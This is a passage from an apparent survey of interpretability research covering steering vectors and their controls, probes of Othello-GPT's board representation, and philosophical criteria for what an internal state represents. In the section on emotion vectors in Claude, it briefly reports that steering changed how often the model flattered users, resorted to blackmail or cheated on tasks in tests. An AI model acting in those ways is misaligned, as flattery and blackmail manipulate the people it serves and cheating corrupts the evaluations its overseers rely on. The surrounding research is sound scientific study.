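Even when a network represents the variable, steering can't identify which direction represents it. In the toy Network 3, the hidden layer holds $a$, $b$ and Z, and the output copies Z. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the hidden layer raises the output by 1. Adding (5, −3, 1) has the same effect on every input because the output doesn't depend on the first two units, but only (0, 0, 1) points along the Z unit.

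Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. If the change is small, the network's output scores $o$ respond almost linearly:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how sensitive each output score is to each coordinate of the activation. If $v_0$ is in the null space of $J$, meaning $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors steer as well as $v$ does.

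The algebra is correct, but it is less clear that language models have such a null space. $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than the activation has dimensions, so it could have no null space. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to be in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption with the finding that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But the output can be sensitive to a direction along which activations never vary, as the dormant directions behind subspace illusions show. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of $J$.

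Its experiments support a weaker claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath took a steering vector $v$ for each of five traits, added random perpendicular vectors to it, and used classifiers to score the resulting text. Scores with and without the added vectors differed by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by the usual convention. Some similarity was inevitable, since both vectors in each comparison contained $v$. But for formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering with $v$ moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. The perpendicular vectors therefore affected the output in ways that a formality classifier doesn't measure.

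Still, vectors that point in different directions can steer the same behaviour about equally well. Braun (2025) found this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by comparing vectors made from seven types of prompt. A researcher who had tried only one type might have taken its vector for the model's own direction for that behaviour.

### Comparing a steering vector with the model's own activations

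*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether successful steering recreates an activation that the model normally produces. It used function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks. Each prompt gives ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, then a new word. A shuffled version pairs the same words with the wrong translations. The method finds the attention heads (components that move information between positions) whose outputs on correct prompts help most when inserted into shuffled ones. The function vector is the average of those outputs over 45 correct prompts.

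Shih and colleagues added the vector to 64 new shuffled prompts and measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. For comparison, they replaced the last position's activation after every remaining layer with the one from the correct prompt. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the effect of this replacement.

| Change made at one layer | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense |
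|---|---|---|
| Add the task's own vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Add another task's vector, same length | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Add this prompt's natural change, enlarged to the same length | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Add the average natural change, enlarged to the same length | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Add a random direction, same length | −0.316 | 0.175 |
| Add the task's own vector, shrunk to natural length | 0.017 | 0.007 |
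| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | −0.015 | 0.014 |

"Natural change" means the difference between the model's activations on the correct prompt and on the shuffled prompt. In Llama, only the task's own vector had a substantial effect. In Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well as the task's own vector, including a vector for a different task. Someone who tested only the task's own vector would have thought steering worked for the same reason in both models. The two models were tested on different tasks, at different layers and steering strengths, so the results don't show a general difference between Llama and Qwen.

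The steering vector for Llama was also 26 times as long as the median natural change, and the one for Qwen was 77 times as long. When shrunk to natural length, the vectors had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost none either. Steering at this layer and position therefore didn't work by restoring a state that the model normally reaches there.

The model may still have such a state elsewhere. The chosen heads are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues added the vectors after layers 7 and 8, where the natural activation could not yet contain those heads' output. In a separate test, they added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a lasting task state of its own.

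### Changing what the labels mean

In another test, Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels in the prompt, then swapped the labels and kept the task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%.

Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the same effect when label 1 is correct. A vector that promotes the correct answer should make $g_0$ positive and $g_1$ negative. A vector that simply promotes label 0 should make both positive. Shih and colleagues separate the two with

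$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2},$$

where $S$ measures the part of the effect that follows the correct answer and $T$ the part that stays with the label. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.315 and $T$ was −1.094, so $g_0$ was about −1.41 and $g_1$ about −0.78. Steering pushed the model towards label 1 whichever label was correct. In Llama, $S$ was −0.250 and $T$ was 0.225, so $g_0$ was about −0.03 and $g_1$ about 0.48. Steering had almost no effect when label 0 was correct, and pushed towards label 0 when it was wrong.

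A concept and the words that express it usually go together, so changing an internal variable for the right answer usually produces the same output as directly raising the probability of certain words. Swapping the labels makes the two produce different outputs. If $v$ set a variable that later layers use to select a label, those layers would apply the new assignment to it, as they do without steering. The results therefore rule out that these vectors are a general signal for "the correct answer", but not that they carry something narrower about the task.

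### A vector that sets a variable

The same paper describes a vector that does behave like a variable. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they added the difference between the average activations for its two values, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written text unchanged.

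This edit has the form of a steering vector, but the experimenters knew what the model should predict next. The next value of the bit depends on both the current state and the upcoming move. When the original and edited states led to different next values, the model gave the one for the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With random edits of the same rank, it did so about 2% of the time. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the upcoming move, the model's prediction changed to match, which could not have happened if the vector only pushed towards a fixed answer.

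A copy of the model trained only on final answers stayed at chance on this test, even though a probe could read the written bit perfectly. The model that passed had learned to write out every state, so the result doesn't show that models keep such variables without that training.

Shih and colleagues also made a function vector for one version of this task. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Later layers may convert one change into the other, but two interventions with similar success rates don't necessarily change the same thing.

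### Controls for a steering claim

Several simpler explanations can account for a successful steering experiment, and each calls for a different control:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance this large changes the behaviour |
| Structured directions of equal size, such as vectors for other concepts | Many vectors made from real activations have this effect |
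| The same vector at natural size | The effect needs activations that the network never produces |
| Other tasks, including some with the same possible answers | The vector makes certain words more likely |
| New contexts in which the concept makes a different prediction | The vector tracks something that went with the concept in the original prompts |

"Equal size" is harder to define than it looks, because some directions disturb the network much more than others of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore scale each direction until it changes the next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change of strength $c$ along $v$, this is about

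$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction.

One audit tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. When 320 random directions were scaled to disturb the model as much as the vector did, they had on average 26.5% of its effect, and none matched it. So the direction matters, but a good part of the effect doesn't depend on it. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, which makes it hard to argue that the model itself uses this exact direction.

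Luo and colleagues also made structured controls by randomly swapping the positive and negative prompts within each pair before averaging. Four of the 320 resulting vectors beat the original. Random swaps rarely cancel the original direction completely, and scaling up the shuffled vector restores what remains of it. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. Because a shuffled control can do well by retaining some of the original direction, Luo and colleagues recommend reporting each control's cosine with the original.

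To test the vector in a new context, the experimenters used 64 facts and had the user assert either a wrong answer or the right one. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve its answers when the user is wrong and not worsen them when the user is right. The experimenters tested two models with two scoring methods each. Scores rose in all four cases when the user was wrong but fell in three of them when the user was right, as expected of a vector that makes a model contradict the user. Human raters also judged the models' free answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models whose scores had fallen, they found that the rate of correct facts rose by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not fall when the user was right. Whether a vector seems to make a model more truthful or just more likely to contradict the user can thus depend on how the experimenter measures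 the behaviour.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows why some of the other tasks should have the same possible answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It answered "entailment" almost every time and missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob". Yuan and Vlachos made a steering vector from the difference between activations on problems the model got right and those it got wrong. Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy to 100%.

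They then applied the vector to 500 entailment problems, a type the model had been getting 99.6% right. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now labeled 298 of them contradictions. The model's successes had nearly all been on entailment problems and its failures on contradictions, so the vector captured the difference between the two labels. Questions on unrelated topics would not have revealed this, since their answers never use those labels.

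Two other tests support the same conclusion. Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracies as steering on the original task and three other benchmarks. Steering only at the final label corrected every answer, while steering only during the model's written reasoning corrected none. The paper states that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without breaking the entailments, but its results list perfect accuracy for some weaker settings. A weaker vector may therefore have smaller side effects than the collapse at full strength suggests.

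### The case for steering as evidence

Steering fails for many concepts, and the pattern of successes and failures is itself informative. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared steering across six models and 38 datasets. For each vector they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

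which is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets of activations, divided by the total variance within the sets. It correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely $v$ matched that direction. This suggests that steering tends to work when $v$ has found a real feature, although the artificial data contained such a feature by design and the evidence from real models is only correlational.

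The strongest evidence comes from steering that follows the shape of the network's activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 and the model's output probabilities. The seven average activations formed a loop in the order of the week, and so did the seven average outputs, because the model gave most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99. For months of the year the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 when they measured straight-line distances between activations.

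An ordinary steering vector from one day to another cuts straight across the loop. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered this way, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. When they instead moved the activation around the loop, which they call manifold steering, the probability passed through the intervening days in order. Across four tasks, straight-line steering moved the outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as manifold steering did.

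They also worked backward, choosing a path through the normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found lay closer to the loop ($R^2 = 0.77$) than a straight line did (0.42). In another task, the model had learned the layout of a 5 × 5 grid from its prompt. Steering along one dimension of the grid barely changed the position in the other, which is good evidence of specificity.

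Manifold steering avoids unnaturally large vectors because it keeps activations close to those the model produces on its own. It also gives detailed predictions of the outputs along the path. Some of its success is unsurprising, since a path through the average activation for Wednesday should make the model answer "Wednesday". The search for activations covered only 32 dimensions, all from the subspace where the researchers had fitted the loop.

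The weekday experiment also concerns the answer the model is about to give. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by answer and used layer 28 of 32, near the end of the model. They showed that the model's internal state for its answer has a shape that controls the output. They did not test whether a later step could compute with the edited day, for instance by adding two more days to it, as later steps could with the edited bit in the state-tracking model.

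### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used the same vectors both to read emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to steer them. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To compute each emotion's vector, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

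The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one message, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, activation along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, they asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, and used the model's choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Activities with a higher reading on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings ($r = 0.71$), and those with a higher reading on the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones ($r = -0.74$). They then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions,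 the more positively a vector's reading correlated with the ratings, the more steering with that vector tended to raise them ($r = 0.85$).

This experiment controls well for the possibility that the steering vector merely promoted one answer label. The model answered "A" or "B", and every activity appeared in both positions, so the vector could raise an activity's overall rating only if its effect depended on the activity and not just the letter.

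The steering experiment is also good evidence that a vector's direction matters, because 35 vectors of the same relative strength had different effects, as the readings predicted. But these effects may mostly reflect a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, which was the main way the emotion vectors differed. Evidence that each emotion has its own variable would have to come from equally pleasant emotions that lead to different choices.

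The size of the added vectors is a weaker point in the steering evidence. They were half as long as a typical activation, but the relevant comparison is with how much activations vary along each vector when the model reads about different activities. The correlations between readings and ratings come from activations of natural size, but they are not interventions. Adding random vectors of the same length would also show how far any large disturbance shifts the ratings.

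The vectors carry over to new contexts. Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering with emotion vectors derived from stories about fictional characters also changes how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or cheats on tasks in tests. We would expect an emotion to affect many behaviours, so side effects alone don't count against interpreting the vectors as representations of emotions. That interpretation depends on whether each vector changes each behaviour in the direction its emotion should.

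The vectors track the emotion relevant to the text that the model is reading or about to write, which is narrower than the Assistant's mood. When the text returns to a person mentioned earlier, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character wasn't expressing it. Its accuracy on new examples from the same kinds of dialogue was between 39% and 83%, compared with 7% for chance. But in ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so the researchers did not accept the probe as evidence that the model keeps a lasting emotional state for each character.

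## The board state in networks trained on Othello moves

In a board game, the moves determine the latent variable, the board state, exactly, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the true board after every move. They can't check a probe for a fictional character's emotions this way, because they can't look up the character's true emotional state.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

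The written record lists only the squares where players place discs. Suppose Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and Black opens with F4. The white disc on E4 now lies between two black discs, so it turns black, but the record shows only "F4". A disc can flip many times in a game, so its current colour can depend on moves all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. Each move was given as an arbitrary token standing for one of the 60 playable squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. They trained one version on about 140,000 games between human players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the first version and 0.01% for the second, compared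 with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorising games can't explain how rarely the network predicts illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and still only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong at the best layer of each network.

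| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objection to flexible probes, that the probe may have computed the board itself. The result from the untrained network is partial evidence against this, because a flexible probe got a quarter of the squares wrong there even though the activations also carry information about the moves.

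Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues edited the network's activations. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activation at the last move by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in five successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and can undo a single change. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

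The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, relative to the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and there the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from games that contained them. An edit that merely damaged the network would also be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the right moves.

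### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network, trained on random games, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" (or "theirs") if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. A linear probe for these labels was 90.9% accurate at the earliest stage they tested and reached 99.6% in later layers. Their linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

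The toy networks explain how both results can be true. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "theirs", and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The disc is black exactly when $m = t$, which is the negation of $m$ XOR $t$. A layer that holds $m$ and $t$ separately is like the hidden layer of Network 1, so only a non-linear probe can read the colour from it.

If this explanation is right, a linear probe should identify which squares are empty but classify the colours of the discs little better than chance. About 47% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were occupied, so guessing their colours at random would give an error of about 23.5% across all squares. The linear probes' errors on this network were between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer.

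The objection to the flexible probe was therefore partly right. The probe probably computed only the conversion from "mine" and "theirs" to black and white, not the flips.

The relative labels also suit the task better because the rules are the same for both players. A network that uses "mine" and "theirs" needs only one set of rules for legal moves. With "black" and "white", it would also have to account for whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves or only to the opponent's.

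They could also change a disc from "theirs" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with gradient descent. This is steering, but its predicted effect is much more specific than usual, because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal and which should not.

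A probe may thus fail because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed even though the network stored an equivalent description of the board in linear form. Nanda and colleagues say that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network when they choose labels. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the quantity in Newton's law.

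The network also represents variables that a researcher might not think to look for. A linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 97%. This information affects the network's predicted moves, since subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced the prediction errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

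### How much the moves give away

Even an accurate probe might rely on information that is easy to get from the moves. Players alternate, so the record nearly always shows who placed each disc, and many discs still have their original colour. Garg measured how well this kind of information predicts the board with three baselines, each given more information about the moves than the last. None of the baselines simulates flips. The maximum possible score is 1, because the full sequence of moves determines the board.

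| Prediction based on | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also recent moves and their distance | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Headroom recovered by the linear probe | −30% | 92% |
| Headroom recovered by the non-linear probe | 45% | 92% |

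The last two rows use the richest floor, which is effectively the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, so its score is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers nearly all of the headroom above the floor, which lacks only the effect of flips.

The choice of floor matters a lot for the black and white probes. Against the lowest floor, the linear probe would have recovered 33% of the headroom instead of −30%, and the non-linear probe 72% instead of 45%. The choice hardly matters for "mine" and "theirs", because the linear probe recovers 96% of the headroom above the lowest floor. Garg also trained the non-linear probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, which probably explains why they scored 0.89 instead of 0.98, so the 45% is a lower bound.

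Garg points out that a floor that approximated flips with rules of thumb would be higher and leave less headroom. This limitation is important because some researchers think the network itself approximates flips this way.

### A board built from heuristics

The obvious way to find the current board is to replay the game, updating the board after each move. Each update depends on the previous one, so a transformer would need about as many layers as moves, as Nanda and colleagues note. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, for games of up to 60 moves.

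A 2024 analysis proposed that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one example from that analysis, a second-layer neuron that follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, update B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

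The rule is right when the new disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against another disc of the same colour on D4. But it doesn't check D4. If D4 is empty and A4 was legal because of a different line, B4 and C4 don't flip, and the neuron pushes all three squares towards the wrong answer. Other neurons must then outweigh the mistakes. Consistent with this, the 2024 analysis found that the probe's reading of a square often strengthened and weakened several times in the first five layers. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere.

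*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) suggests that the attention layers do some of this computation by copying each square's colour from earlier moves, so the network doesn't have to work out every square from scratch. The paper presents this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry interpretable rules. Its theory of how the network computes flips failed when tested, so that step remains unexplained.

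Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree uses at most four yes-or-no tests, such as whether D1 is "theirs", to make a prediction. In the sixth layer (layer 5 in the paper), trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with the output of their trees left the network's move predictions accurate, while removing them from this layer and the next harmed those predictions much more.

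They also tested individual rules. For example, a square can be legal because of a diagonal or because of a row. If certain neurons detect the diagonal, switching them off should make the network less likely to predict the square when only the diagonal makes it legal, but not when only the row does. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first kind of case and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the first kind of case, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also detect that the move is legal.

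These neurons are better evidence for a board than against one, because their rules are about the state of the board rather than the sequence of moves. Trees that used the board as read from the network's activations worked about as well as trees that used the true board. These results suggest that local rules in the early layers work out the colours, and local rules in the later layers use them to find legal moves.

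The network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use both the simpler rule and the board representation.

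The network's predictions are also less reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error that Li and colleagues reported, because they counted only the single most likely move. Nanda and colleagues found that the board probes also become less accurate late in the game. Heuristics that fail on complicated boards could explain both trends, but neither study tested this.

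### Evidence for a shared board code

A network could in principle store 64 unrelated answers, one for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for common structure by building a probe from one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

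$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c,$$

where $B$ is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activation. The vectors for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" are the same for every square. This probe was 99% accurate, and edits based on it produced almost no errors even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

The reduction is modest, though. An ordinary linear probe needs two independent directions per square to separate three labels, or 128 in total, while the shared probe reads the board from a matrix of 52 × 2 = 104 numbers. Lee and colleagues also tried ten strengths for each edit on every test case, which makes it easier to find one that works. The success of combined edits is more informative, because it shows that the network can use new combinations of squares.

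*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested whether a network's code for the board depends on the rules of the game. The researchers trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in either variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself. So the parts of the network that read the board can use the same code whichever rules produced it.

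In a third variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. After a rotation to align them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had evidently learned the same arrangement for both versions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes. They trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the activations matched closely, in some cases even without using paired examples to learn the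 map. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

But they compared the models' final hidden layers. Models that predict the same legal moves might have similar activations there whether or not they computed a board first. And when the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were illegal. With an error rate below 0.1% for each move, that figure should be less than 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that single-move tests don't reveal difficulties with longer sequences. The result is also hard to reconcile with a model that updates its board reliably.

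### Is a board built from heuristics still a board?

The heuristics account describes how the network computes the colours, so evidence of clumsy rules in the early layers doesn't refute the claim that the network represents the board. A network could compute the right colours through thousands of such rules and still have a single state that the later layers use.

Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the latent state. This definition is too weak to settle the dispute because it requires only that the board be decodable. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, has a more demanding idea, in which many early circuits contribute to a single representation of the board and many later circuits use it. The question is then whether all the later circuits respond to the same state.

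A single disc can affect the legality of several moves in different directions. If the network kept a separate record of that disc for each move, editing one record would change some of the moves and leave others as they were, and the score would count the unchanged moves as errors. The editing experiments left only 0.10 to 0.12 errors per board, so few moves, if any, could rely on separate records. If a more precise edit, at one layer and of natural size, changed only some of the moves that depend on a disc, that would be a reason to reject the idea of a shared board.

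Those who emphasise heuristics usually judge the network instead by whether it has learned how Othello works. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish keeping track of the state of the world from finding a compact principle that connects the facts, and argue that a model can have sophisticated mechanisms and crude heuristics side by side. By this distinction, Othello-GPT keeps track of the board but may have no general principle for flips. Finding one mechanism that handles flips the same way everywhere on the board would count against the heuristics account. Finding that illegal predictions are concentrated on boards where the known rules misfire, such as those with an empty D4, would support it.

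A network that relies on the board should predict the same legal moves after any sequences of moves that lead to the same board with the same player to move, and both sides should accept this as a test. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which the network trained on human games failed it, predicting a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games passed, although other work suggests that when Othello models are applied to new tasks, they generalize based on which moves are legal and not on the board itself. The probes also had a higher error on the network trained on human games (9.4%) than on the one trained on random games (1.7%). The case for a represented board is therefore strong for the network trained on random games and much weaker for the one trained on human games, even though both usually predict legal moves.

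## What an internal state is about, and how it can be wrong

Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and when they edit those activations, the network predicts different moves. So the board is both accessible and used. But the internal state they edit could be about something correlated with the board, such as the set of legal moves.

Correlation is too common to settle what an internal state is about. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke carries information about fire. Neither the rings nor the smoke can be mistaken. If a tree grows two rings in one year, anyone who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the tree has made no error. A representation can be false, and Wu counts this among the core features of the kind of state that theories of mind try to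 explain.

Error is also hard to explain if representation is just correlation. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse case is a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if it represents that, the horse case is not a mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, call this the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Baker and colleagues give another example, in which someone puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain the error.

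### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property Z:

- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

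Her example is a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding would test this in three steps:

1. Train probes for part of speech. If they succeed on new sentences, the activations carry the information.
2. Change the activation $h$ to $a(h)$ so that the probes become less certain about Z. For every plausible probe $g$, the entropy of its prediction must rise: $H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.
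3. Find an input the network gets wrong, and change the activation so that the probes' predictions move closer to the true label. If $p$ is the true distribution over labels, every plausible probe must satisfy
$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g(a(h))) < \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g(h)).$$
If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented Z.

In the example, BERT should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical once the activation marks "waltzes" as a noun. Harding requires several probes as stand-ins for the later layers because nobody knows how those layers decode the information. The changes must also have almost no effect on probes for other properties.

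The phrase "in the expected way" excludes general damage. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output has changed, but not in number.

The Othello experiments mostly ran the third step in reverse, by putting a wrong disc into the network's representation of the board. A test for misrepresentation would start from an illegal prediction, find a disc that the probe reads wrongly, correct it in the representation, and check whether the prediction becomes legal.

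Whether changing a unit's value corrects an error or introduces one depends on what counts as the network's task. In the faulty version of the toy Network 3, the Z unit is 1 when the bits $a$ and $b$ differ and also when both are 1, so its values match $a$ OR $b$. If the task is to compute XOR, setting the unit to 0 when both bits are 1 corrects the output, so the unit was misrepresenting whether the bits differ. If the task is to compute OR, the unit is right on all four inputs, and the same change introduces an error. Harding stipulates the task, so on her account a state represents something only relative to a task.

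### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the third criterion. Yetman argues that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman claims that these four conditions are sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

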